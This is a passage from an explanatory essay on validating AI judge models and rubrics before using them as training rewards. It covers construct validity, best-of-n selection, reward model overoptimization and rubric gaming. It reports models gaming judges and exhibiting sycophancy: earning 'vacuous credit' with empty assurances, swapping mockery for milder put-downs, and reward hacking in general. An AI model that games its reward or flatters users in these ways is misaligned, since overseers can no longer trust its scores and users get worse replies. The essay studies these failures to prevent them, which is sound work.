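Applying written criteria still takes judgment. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's answers on 600 rubric items with a person's. The two agreed on about 91% of the items, counted by weight, but their disagreements clustered around qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. A tactful reply depends mostly on qualities of that kind, so a team should expect lower agreement on "Avoids suggesting the user should have known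 better?" than on "Gives the correct fact?"

The two methods also work together. Xie and colleagues kept the written items but trained a small classifier to decide whether a reply met each one, based on the internal activity of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. On science questions, the classifier matched GPT-4o's verdicts far better than the same model's written verdicts did, scoring 0.835 against 0.443 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the classifier supplied the training reward, another model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge model supplying the reward, the score reached only 0.594, and the judge took more than ten times as long to produce its verdicts. Because the classifier learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, it will tend to repeat GPT-4o's mistakes.

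The tact team can also use a trained scorer to find what its rubric misses. It scores the working entries with both the scorer and the rubric, then reads the ones where the results differ most. If a reply meets every rubric item but gets a low mark from the scorer, and people dislike it too, the team looks for the most similar successful reply and tries to name the difference. If people like the reply, the scorer may have learned a shortcut. Sometimes the judges agree that a reply is tactless but can't explain why, so the entry stays in the library without a matching rubric item.

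## What shows that a measure tracks the quality

The invented team turns its rubric into instructions for a judge model, which accepts a reply as tactful or rejects it. The team tries the judge out on working entries, then runs it once on the 200 sealed entries.

| People's label | Entries | Accepted | Rejected | Judge model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear success | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Near-miss | 60 | 27 | 33 | 55% |
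| Clear failure | 60 | 3 | 57 | 95% |
| All | 200 | 102 | 98 | 81% |

The judge model's verdicts match people's on 162 of the 200 entries, so its *accuracy* is 81%. Rejecting every reply would have scored 60%. Its *sensitivity*, the share of successes it accepts, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of near-misses and failures it rejects, is 90 out of 120, or 75%.

That 75% averages two very different results. The judge model rejects almost all the clear failures but only 55% of the near-misses (95% interval roughly 42% to 68%), which are replies that belittle or brush off the user in some small way. It separates near-misses from successes to some extent, since it accepts 90% of successes, but it still accepts 45% of near-misses.

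### Correcting a raw rate

Suppose the judge model now grades 1,000 replies drawn at random from real use and accepts 60% of them. This doesn't mean that 60% are tactful, because it rejects some good replies and accepts some bad ones. If t is the true share of tactful replies, the judge model should accept 90% of those and 25% of the rest:

0.60 = 0.90t + 0.25(1 − t)

t = (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) ≈ 0.54

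The best estimate is therefore 54%, with a margin of error of about 9 points from chance variation in the sealed entries and the new replies. The actual margin is somewhat larger because some of the sealed entries are related.

The calculation also assumes that bad replies in real use are half near-misses and half clear failures, as in the sealed set. The same 60% would mean that only 33% of replies were tactful if the bad ones were all near-misses, and 65% if they were all clear failures.

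The raw rate can rise even when the share of tactful replies stays the same. Suppose half of a model's replies are tactful, a quarter are near-misses and a quarter are clear failures. If a new version turns all the clear failures into near-misses, the judge model will accept 67.5% of its replies instead of 57.5%. Training on the judge model's scores could shift the mix in the same way.

People can estimate the mix by reading 100 of the new replies. But that would also give them a direct estimate of the share of replies that are tactful, with a margin of about 10 points. The judge model therefore saves work only if the mix is stable enough that people can reuse their estimate of it for later batches.

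### Validity and reliability

These calculations treat people's labels as the truth about tact. Whether the judge model's verdicts measure tact is a question of *construct validity*. A construct is an attribute, such as cheerfulness, that people infer from behaviour because they can't observe it directly. According to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), researchers have to investigate construct validity whenever they interpret a test as a measure of an attribute and have no fully adequate standard to check the test against.

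Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, patients diagnosed with anxiety should score higher than other people, and friends should describe high scorers as tense. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career goals. If only the predictions about anxiety come true, anxiety is the better interpretation, though still not proven. Cronbach and Meehl say that the task is to state how valid a test is, not to declare it valid.

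Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish *reliability* from validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Getting the same verdicts from two runs of the judge model, or a high kappa between two colleagues with the same guidelines, is evidence of reliability.

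A reliable measure can still be wrong. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives the example of testing AI agents on simulated customers who behave unlike real ones. Graders can agree perfectly about how well an agent did and still learn little about how it would do with real people. Many researchers don't even report reliability properly. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing agents, chosen partly to illustrate known problems, and found that 26 give no agreement statistic that corrects for chance.

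Cronbach and Meehl warn that making a measure more consistent can make it less valid. If the team replaced its six rubric questions with six questions about politeness, the answers would agree with one another more closely, but the rubric would no longer check whether the reply corrected the mistake.

### Four kinds of evidence

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that checking a measure against labelled data, which some developers think is enough, covers only one very narrow kind of validity. They draw several other kinds from the social sciences, and a library of judged examples can help with some of them.

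*Content validity* is the degree to which a measure covers the important parts of the quality and leaves out everything else. The team can list the reasons recorded in its library and check that some rubric question covers each one. The team used this check to discover that nothing in the rubric penalized a one-word dismissal. But if the library's examples involve only adults, the check won't reveal that the rubric ignores children. To find that gap, the team needs to ask people who know about correcting children, such as teachers and parents.

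*Convergent evidence* comes from a different way of measuring the same quality. For example, a day after users have checked the facts, the team could ask them whether the correction was clear and respectful, and compare their answers with the judge model's verdicts. The team can do this only for replies in the library that came from actual use, because the others have no real user to ask. A second judge model with the same instructions would be a poor substitute because it might share the first one's biases.

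Campbell and Fiske show how misleading a single method can be. In a study from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy. The children may have rated classmates they liked highly on everything. A judge model could likewise rate fluent replies highly on everything, so the team should have it rate other qualities too, such as accuracy, and check whether the ratings correlate.

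*Discriminant evidence* shows that a measure is distinct from measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of "social intelligence" that failed this requirement. The three subtests they analyse correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

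A library is particularly useful here because it can contain cases that show tact or a similar quality but not both. "Here is your slide" is polite but corrects nothing, and a judge model that accepts many such replies is probably measuring politeness. The team can also calculate how strongly the judge model's scores correlate with something irrelevant. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a supposed test of creativity has a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity.

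*Known-groups evidence* comes from comparing groups that ought to differ. Cronbach and Meehl cite researchers who tested a questionnaire about attitudes to the church by comparing church members with people who didn't go to church. Equal scores would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire. But a perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because some people go to church without much enthusiasm and some who don't go approve of the church.

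The judge model passes an easy test of this kind, accepting 72 of 80 successes and 3 of 60 clear failures. However, the people who labelled the library also defined those groups. A better test would form the groups another way, for example by asking experienced teachers to write one set of corrections as they would to a pupil and another as if they had lost patience. The origin field would record which set each reply came from, and the team could run the judge model on both sets before anyone labelled them.

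### From a loose idea to a score

If the judge model fails one of these tests, the team needs to know whether its idea of tact is wrong or it implemented the right idea badly. Wallach and colleagues separate these questions by dividing measurement into four levels. Their example is text that demeans social groups.

| Level | Demeaning text | Tactful correction (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by demeaning a group | Everything people might mean by correcting someone tactfully |
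| Systematized concept | Chosen groups and language patterns, such as comparing people to animals, with a rule for adding up the occurrences | For users about to present a false statement as true: make the error clear, give the right fact, and don't belittle them |
| Instruments | Annotators, guidelines, and a procedure for adding up their counts | The judge model, its instructions, and the rule for combining its answers |
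| Measurements | A count for each output | A verdict on each reply |

People without technical training can argue about a systematized concept. For example, disabled people might object that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". A better classifier wouldn't fix that, because the problem is in the concept. If a bug leaves one of the listed patterns out of the total, the concept may be fine and the problem is in the instrument.

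Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from a loose idea to a measurement instrument. Two popular tests for stereotypes define the term only broadly, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding. They might disagree, for instance, about whether a true generalization about a group can be a stereotype.

One judged case in a library, with a reason, could have settled that question. A library might even replace the systematized concept altogether. Cronbach and Meehl lend this some support, since they accept that a new construct may be little more than a summary of observed cases, with hardly any theory behind it. But calling the cases a group involves guessing which further cases belong to it, and that guess may be wrong.

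Labels alone can't define a quality, because many concepts fit the same cases. The invented library comes closer, since it also records reasons and decisions about scope, such as the exception for fiction. The team should still write a page that summarises those decisions and lists the remaining disagreements. If tact is a family resemblance concept, the page will never be a complete definition, but users and other outsiders can dispute it without reading 500 entries.

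### How well published benchmarks do

Most published benchmarks come with a definition, but many offer little evidence of validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmark papers from leading conferences. The experts found that 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". They found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

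The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that only argued that their tasks were realistic. The reviewing also involved judgment. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale that corrects for chance.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for convergent and discriminant evidence. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then excluded eight benchmarks because their scores barely separated the models or formatting problems distorted the rankings. They compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks for the same property should rank models similarly, and benchmarks for different properties should agree less.

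Benchmarks for bias often ranked models differently from one another, as did benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, and some of the correlations were negative. By contrast, reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks, so the rankings gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, seems to measure reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias.

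In a comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if both used a judge model. Once they accounted for this, sharing a subject no longer predicted similar rankings. A team that validates one judge model by comparing it with another should therefore expect some agreement unrelated to tact.

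These results don't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because two good bias tests could rank models differently if they measure different kinds of bias. The ability tests may also rank models similarly because some models do better on almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that common statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often measure model size instead.

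A judge model meant to measure tact may be rewarding general competence if it ranks ten models in the same order as a mathematics test does. Testing the judge on a near-miss and its matching success is a useful check, because general competence can't explain a preference between two replies that contain the same facts and do the same work.

### The circularity objection

A sceptic could object that most of the evidence from a library is circular, because the same people chose the cases, labelled them and wrote the reasons behind the rubric. If they all think "Bold claim!" is friendly teasing, the judge model will learn to accept it, and testing the model on the sealed entries won't reveal this shared bias, because the labels on those entries reflect it too.

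Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem in psychology. Suppose a researcher tests whether counting the dots in a drawing is a sign of compulsive rigidity by comparing it with a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be no worse a sign of rigidity than straightening a blotter, so the researcher has no good reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the truth.

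A measure can also become an accepted standard despite its known flaws. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, say this happened to Perspective, Google's detector that HateCheck tested. A popular benchmark uses Perspective to score the toxicity of models' outputs. A developer who relied on Perspective's scores alone in 2020 would have counted more than half of HateCheck's harmless messages as toxic.

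### The reply from thermometry

Early scientists faced the same circular problem with temperature. To check a thermometer, they needed to know the true temperature, but they had no trusted thermometer to measure it with. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) examines how they tested thermometers without relying on the thermometers themselves. Chang calls the general process *epistemic iteration*, in which inquirers start from an imperfect position and use what they find to correct that starting point (The HPS Podcast, *Audience Faves*, 2023).

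Cronbach and Meehl told a short version of the thermometer's history in 1955. People first noticed that some things felt hotter than others. They found that a column of mercury generally rose when things felt hotter, which gave them a reason to take it seriously. Different observers agreed well about the height of the mercury, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, a theory of moving particles explained why heat made mercury expand. By then people trusted the thermometer more than their sense of touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice water and cool to one that has been in hot water, but the thermometer gives one reading.

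In the same way, people's labels can justify a first judge model, which may later expose mistakes in the labels. Suppose the judge model rejects a reply that people had passed. They reread it without knowing the verdict and notice a belittling phrase they had missed. If this happened in most disagreements, the team would have reason to trust the judge model over a single reader. The current version is far from reliable enough for that, since it accepts 27 of the 60 near-misses.

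The history of thermometry shows that a circular start can lead to a good measure, but not that it usually does. People came to trust thermometers because of evidence that didn't depend on touch, such as melting points. The essay *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* draws a similar lesson from Chang's book, that when a pottery kiln is too hot for ordinary thermometers, people should try several ways of measuring its heat and believe the ones that agree. Tact has no fixed reference like a melting point, and psychologists have often failed to find a substitute for one. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is still unknown.

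To avoid circular reasoning, the team needs evidence that didn't come from its own judges. It could ask people from other backgrounds to judge replies without seeing the rubric or the labels, which would reveal a bias specific to the original judges. Once users who were corrected know the facts, the team could also ask them whether they would want to be corrected that way again.

An experiment would give stronger evidence. For each of several common mistakes, the team could write two corrections with the same facts and similar length, one that the judge model accepts and one that it rejects. The team would then show each user one of the two at random, and record whether the user fixed the mistake and whether they felt respected. If neither result differed between the accepted and rejected corrections, the team would have good reason to doubt that the judge model's verdicts tracked tact, however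 well they matched the library. If 80% of users felt respected by the accepted corrections and 70% by the rejected ones, the team would need about 290 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

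## When a measure is ready to be optimized

An experiment with users can show that a judge model's verdicts track how tactful a system's current replies are. That may be enough for a monthly report, because the team can correct for the judge model's average error. A training target has to meet a higher standard, because training changes the replies and favours bad ones that the judge model wrongly accepts.

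### The same score before and after optimization

In the invented case, the judge model accepts 60% of replies in ordinary use. The team estimates that 54% of all replies are tactful, 23% are near-misses and 23% are clear failures. On the sealed entries, the judge model accepted 90% of successes, 45% of near-misses and 5% of clear failures. Suppose the system now draws many replies to each request and sends the user one that the judge model accepts. If every request gets the same mix of replies, about 81% of the replies users receive will be tactful, 17% will be near-misses and 2% will be clear failures.

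That is a large improvement, but drawing more replies won't raise the 81%, because the judge model can't tell the accepted replies apart. Near-misses also make up nine tenths of the remaining failures, up from half.

Training could shift the mix further. If the judge model rejects open mockery but usually accepts mild put-downs, the model being trained may learn to replace mockery with put-downs. If training turns every clear failure into a near-miss, the judge model's specificity falls from 75% to 55%, and the same 60% acceptance rate corresponds to a true share of (0.60 − 0.45) / (0.90 − 0.45), or 33%. Acceptance would have to rise to 69% to keep the true share at 54%. A team that saw acceptance rise from 60% to 68% would probably report progress, although the true share had fallen from 54% to 51%.

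### Choosing among replies to one request

A measure can also agree with people across a whole collection and still be bad at choosing between replies to the same request, which is what best-of-n depends on. Some requests get good replies from almost any model, and others get poor ones. A judge model that recognises the difficult requests will agree with people fairly well overall, even if it is poor at picking the best of four replies to one request.

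In the March 2026 preprint *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four replies from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores from an earlier project. The correlation was 0.47 across all replies, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

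To find out what this means for best-of-4, Landesberg calculated *recovery*, the share of the possible gain that the judge model captures:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average reference score of the replies chosen that way. In the preprint's example, four replies have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The best choice scores 0.90 and a random choice averages about 0.74. If the judge model gives all four the same score, the choice is random and recovery is 0%. Always choosing the second-best reply would give a recovery of −27%, which is worse than choosing at random.

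GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both replies the same score in about two thirds of the pairs that shared a prompt.

In a separate test with two replies per prompt, Landesberg asked GPT-5 directly which was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The 61.2% is probably too optimistic for a team planning to use best-of-4, because choosing between two replies is easier and 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad reply. Landesberg also found that, on a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair among four replies did worse than scoring each reply separately.

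Easy cases can make a judge model look much better than it is. Adding the deliberately bad replies to the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, though GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other replies. The clear failures also make the tact team's judge model look better, because it rejects 95% of them.

Some judge models do better, such as GPT-5.2, which had a recovery of 69.4% on 500 of the prompts. But performance may be worse when all the replies come from one model, as they do in most uses of best-of-n. In one such pilot, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%, though the evidence is weak because the pilot had only 24 prompts. The reference scores may also differ from what people would prefer. And Landesberg studied single choices with a fixed judge model, so the results don't show what happens when a developer trains on the scores repeatedly.

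### Accuracy, ties and noise in training

A more accurate judge model doesn't always produce a better trained model. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026) by training two small models on medical and science questions. For each item on a rubric, a judge model either marked whether an answer met it or rated the answer from 0 to 10. A larger model that wasn't involved in the training graded the results.

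The models trained on ratings did better than those trained on true-or-false answers in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge model. Yet that judge model's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false answers in every setting tested. Ratings probably worked better because they produced fewer ties. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and if all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The tact team's judge model only accepts or rejects, so it should probably give finer scores before anyone trains a model on them.

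Checking each rubric item separately beat checking them all at once in 10 of the 16 comparisons, though most of the differences were small. The weaker judge model became more lenient when it had to check all the items at once. The final grader was also a language model using rubrics, so it may have shared some of the judge models' faults.

Judge models can also be noisy, giving the same reply different scores on different runs. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, the news and information company, trained its own models. Before reinforcement learning, the developers screened rewards by the signal-to-noise ratio of the judge models' scores, which they found to be an imperfect but useful predictor. When they built pairs of better and worse texts from factuality scores, they also dropped any pair whose scores differed by less than 0.10.

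The tact team could check its judge model for noise by having it score each of eight replies to the same request five times. If a single reply's scores vary as much as the eight replies' average scores do, training will largely reward replies that scored high by chance.

Steadier judging can improve training without any change in the goal. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that operates phones. Its success rate rose from 72.52% to 77.42% after the developers rebuilt the judging. They had the judge model assess each attempt five times. They also required each attempt to meet every condition on a list, when meeting one had sometimes been enough before. Because they made both changes, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from repeating the judgment.

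### How far a score can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to carefully measure the characteristic curve of overoptimization. Having people judge enough replies would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized against the smaller models, and used the large one to check whether the replies had really improved.

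They measured the amount of optimization by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares a changed model with the original. For each reply the changed model writes, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely that reply has become, and then averages over replies. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward, measured from the original model's average, followed

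true reward = d(a − bd)

Here a describes how well the smaller reward model works at first, and b describes how quickly its errors reduce the gain. The slope of this curve is a − 2bd, so the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance, the gain is gone. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| n | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
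| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes early, and the decline is slow enough to miss. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random error alone need not cause a decline, as in benign Goodhart. A decline means that either very large errors are too common or the score rewards something harmful.

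For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed a different curve, d(a − b ln d), and the same gain required a much larger KL divergence. A team that finds a safe n for best-of-n therefore can't use the matching KL divergence as a limit for reinforcement learning. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Some developers, including Chen and colleagues, now leave the penalty out.

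*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimization even in methods that leave out the reward model and train directly on people's choices. The reinforcement learning curve fits those results well.

More judged cases allow more optimization, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the possible gain that depends on the smaller of the KL divergence and roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimizing the score beyond what the comparisons support adds no benefit and risks overoptimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore only about doubles the safe KL divergence.

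In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, the highest true reward grew roughly as this theory predicts. However, Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model in place of people, and they didn't test training. They found the best n for each reward model using the true reward, which a team without a trusted measure can't do.

### How training exploits a rubric

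Writing the criteria down doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from a finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that judge models using a rubric preferred the trained version of a model, while judge models without one preferred the original. The trained model had improved mainly on completeness and on items about whether something is present. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed rubrics that left out important kinds of failure.

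During training, a model can also exploit a judge model that gives credit for missing content. Fan and Yoon call points earned by empty assurances or general safety advice *vacuous credit*. A judge using a tact rubric might give credit for "I've made sure the science is right" in a reply that still says summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. If training rewards that sentence, the model could start adding it to replies on every subject.

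Developers can limit this in several ways. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step. Neither method can add a criterion that nobody has thought of, such as one for bereaved users.

### Why readiness needs a limit

Developers generally can't count on an imperfect score to stay safe however hard they optimize it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper considers policies, which are rules, possibly involving chance, for acting in each situation. If every such policy is available, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The only exception is when the true reward is itself the same for every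 policy. The proof covers settings with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward depends only on the current situation and action.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows why chance matters. An owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards the robot only for the attic and bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, a worse result never earns more points. If it can also choose at random, a worse policy can earn more. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point and gives the owner one clean room. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns only 0.5 points on average, but gives the owner an average of 1.5 clean rooms. A language model also chooses its words partly by chance, so it can follow many such mixed policies.

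An imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies if at least two of them behave differently. So a team choosing among five finished models could in principle have an imperfect measure that never ranks a worse model above a better one. But the theorem doesn't help the team find that measure without knowing the true reward.

Under this strict definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies the wrong way round, even if training would never reach either one. Skalse and colleagues therefore say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a looser standard, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the one it started from. By that standard, best-of-60,000 in the table isn't reward hacking, although best-of-64 would give users better replies.

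Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimization. A measure can therefore be ready only for a stated amount of optimization. A team can test the claim that a judge model is "ready for best-of-16 on version A's replies to adults", but "the judge model is ready" is too vague to test.

### Five tests, cheapest first

The tact team can run the tests below on its measure in order and stop at the first failure.

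| Test | The measure fails if | Where the threshold comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed near-misses | It accepts more than 20% of them | Convention |
| Ranking replies to one request | It recovers less than half of the possible best-of-4 gain | Convention, with some evidence from Landesberg on what it takes to reach half |
| Best-of-n at rising n | People like the chosen replies less at the proposed n than at a smaller one | The meaning of overoptimization; the sample size is convention |
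| Short training run | People prefer the original model's replies, or the measure accepts more than 20% of the new near-misses | The definition in *Correlated Proxies* for the first part; convention for the second |
| Stopping rule | Nobody wrote it down before the run, or someone loosened it after seeing results | Ordinary good practice in experiments |

*Sealed near-misses.* The current judge model fails because it accepts 27 of the 60 near-misses, and the limit is 12. The team has to improve it using the working entries, then test it on the sealed ones again and log that use. Even a version that accepts 12 might accept anywhere from 12% to 32% of such replies in general. To be reasonably sure the true rate is below 20%, the team would need a version that accepts no more than five. How strict to be depends on the harm, so a team correcting medical advice might reasonably be stricter than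 one correcting school slides.

*Ranking replies to one request.* The team collects 100 new requests, draws four replies to each from the current model, and asks people to score them without seeing the judge model's scores. The team then calculates recovery. If the interval around recovery includes zero, there is no good evidence that the measure beats a random choice. Landesberg estimates that recovering half the possible gain requires a correlation of about 0.42 within prompts, and recovering three quarters requires about 0.76. These estimates are rough. They also imply that a correlation of 0.17 is enough to recover a quarter, but GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% with a correlation of 0.27.

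*Best-of-n at rising n.* For each of 200 requests, the team uses the measure to choose the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 replies. People compare each chosen reply with an ordinary one, without knowing which is which. Suppose they prefer the chosen reply 58% of the time at n = 4, 64% at 16, 61% at 64 and 54% at 256, while the measure's score keeps rising. The difference between 64% and 61% could easily be chance, but the drop from 64% to 54% is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The team could call the measure ready for best-of-16 but shouldn't use it for best-of-256.

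Some measures will show no decline in the tested range. When Zhang and colleagues used judge models to choose among n answers, the average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points at n = 4 to 17.2 at n = 40. But a language model graded those answers, so the result can't replace blind judgments by people.

After the measure passes the best-of-n test, the team uses it to train an unreleased copy of the model for a few hundred steps. Training can produce replies that the original model would almost never write, so the best-of-n test can miss them. At each of four points during training, people compare 200 of the copy's replies with the original model's replies to the same requests. At two minutes each, the 800 comparisons take about 27 hours.

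People also label new replies as successes, near-misses or failures, so the team can recalculate how often the measure accepts each kind. The old acceptance rates may no longer apply, as when specificity fell to 55%. Someone should also read a few hundred of the new replies together, to catch repeated habits like the goblins.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind for mathematics and programming. Before the main experiments, the researchers trained the same model with four versions of a reward, for 374 updates each. They had decided in advance to keep the version with the largest average gain on about 600 problems, none of them in the final test. That version improved accuracy by 13.3 points, and a simple yes-or-no reward gave the smallest gain. Researchers can check answers to such problems with code and answer keys, but a team working on tact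 would need people to judge the responses at this stage.

Before a full training run, the team writes down a stopping rule: the maximum number of steps, when people will check the replies, what result will end the run, and who decides. Without one, a team watching its score rise will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

The rule also has to allow for repeated checks. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The team could pause at the first bad result and stop for good only if a second sample of replies confirms it. If the team picks the best of ten saved versions, that version will look better than it is, so people should judge it again on new requests.

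No published evidence sets a general pass mark for these tests. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, so a team with at most 90 matched pairs has reason for caution. But that figure comes from older models trained to imitate another model's choices. The 20% limit for near-misses, the 200 requests and the 95% confidence level are conventions, and a team should say so when it reports that a measure has passed.

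### Keeping one measure out of training

Once a developer trains on a score, a rise in that score is no longer good evidence of improvement, since the training would raise it anyway. A second measure not used in training can show whether the replies have improved.

The experiments on rubrics do this with a second set of judge models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge model used in training with an evaluation-only panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A reply earns credit for an item only if all three agree. *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger judge model from a different family to grade replies every 20 training steps. The warning sign is that the training judge's score rises while the second judge's score falls. A judge model that is always too generous shifts its whole curve upwards, but that can't make the two curves move in opposite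 directions.

An outside judge model still misses faults that it shares with the training judge. Because the panel applies the same rubric as the training judge, it can reveal that a model has learned to fool that judge, but not that the rubric leaves something out. The reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found appeared only when judge models worked without the rubric. The tact team should therefore hold a different kind of measure out of training, such as blind comparisons by people or the experiment that records whether users fixed their mistake and felt respected.

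The main drawback of keeping the team's best measure for checking is that users don't get its full benefit. Suppose the team has one judge model that accepts 45% of near-misses and a slower one that accepts 15%. Training on the slower judge would probably produce more tactful replies, so a team that keeps it for checking is knowingly training on the worse one. Training on both may produce a better model, but the team would lose its check.

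Human judgments are the easiest measure to keep out of training, because people can't score the huge number of replies that training produces. A team that can afford regular blind comparisons by people can then train on its best judge model. Otherwise, it makes sense to keep the better judge model out of training when a hidden decline would be expensive or hard to reverse. For best-of-4, which someone can switch off in a minute, the team can reasonably use its best measure and check a sample by hand.

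Like a test set, a measure kept out of training becomes less reliable if the team keeps using it to choose between versions. The team can then move the measure into training, provided they have already built and tested a replacement.

### Withdrawing a measure

A measure that has passed its tests may not stay ready to be optimized. The team should repeat the tests when it changes the model it trains, when people's criteria for tact change, or when it starts serving different users, such as children. It should also repeat them when a supplier updates the language model used as the judge, because the same instructions may then produce different verdicts.

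If the training score rises while the measure kept out of training falls, and a second sample confirms this, the team should stop training on the score. It can then return to the last saved version that people preferred to the original. It also needs to find every set of training data that the score helped to select, because the problem can spread through that data. At OpenAI, mentions of goblins had already entered the data for GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause.

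The team may still be able to use the withdrawn measure in its monthly report, but only after people label a fresh sample of replies and recalculate the acceptance rates. The replies that the measure wrongly accepted belong in the library, with a note in the origin field that they came from a model trained on the measure's scores. The team had no such cases when it built the measure, and any replacement should have to reject them.

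## Sycophancy from first complaints to a training signal

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to praise, agree with or validate its users too much, even when they are wrong or have behaved badly. This is roughly the definition in Klem and Peters (2026), *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT for being sycophantic. Within 15 weeks the company had released GPT-5, a new model trained on a score for sycophancy.

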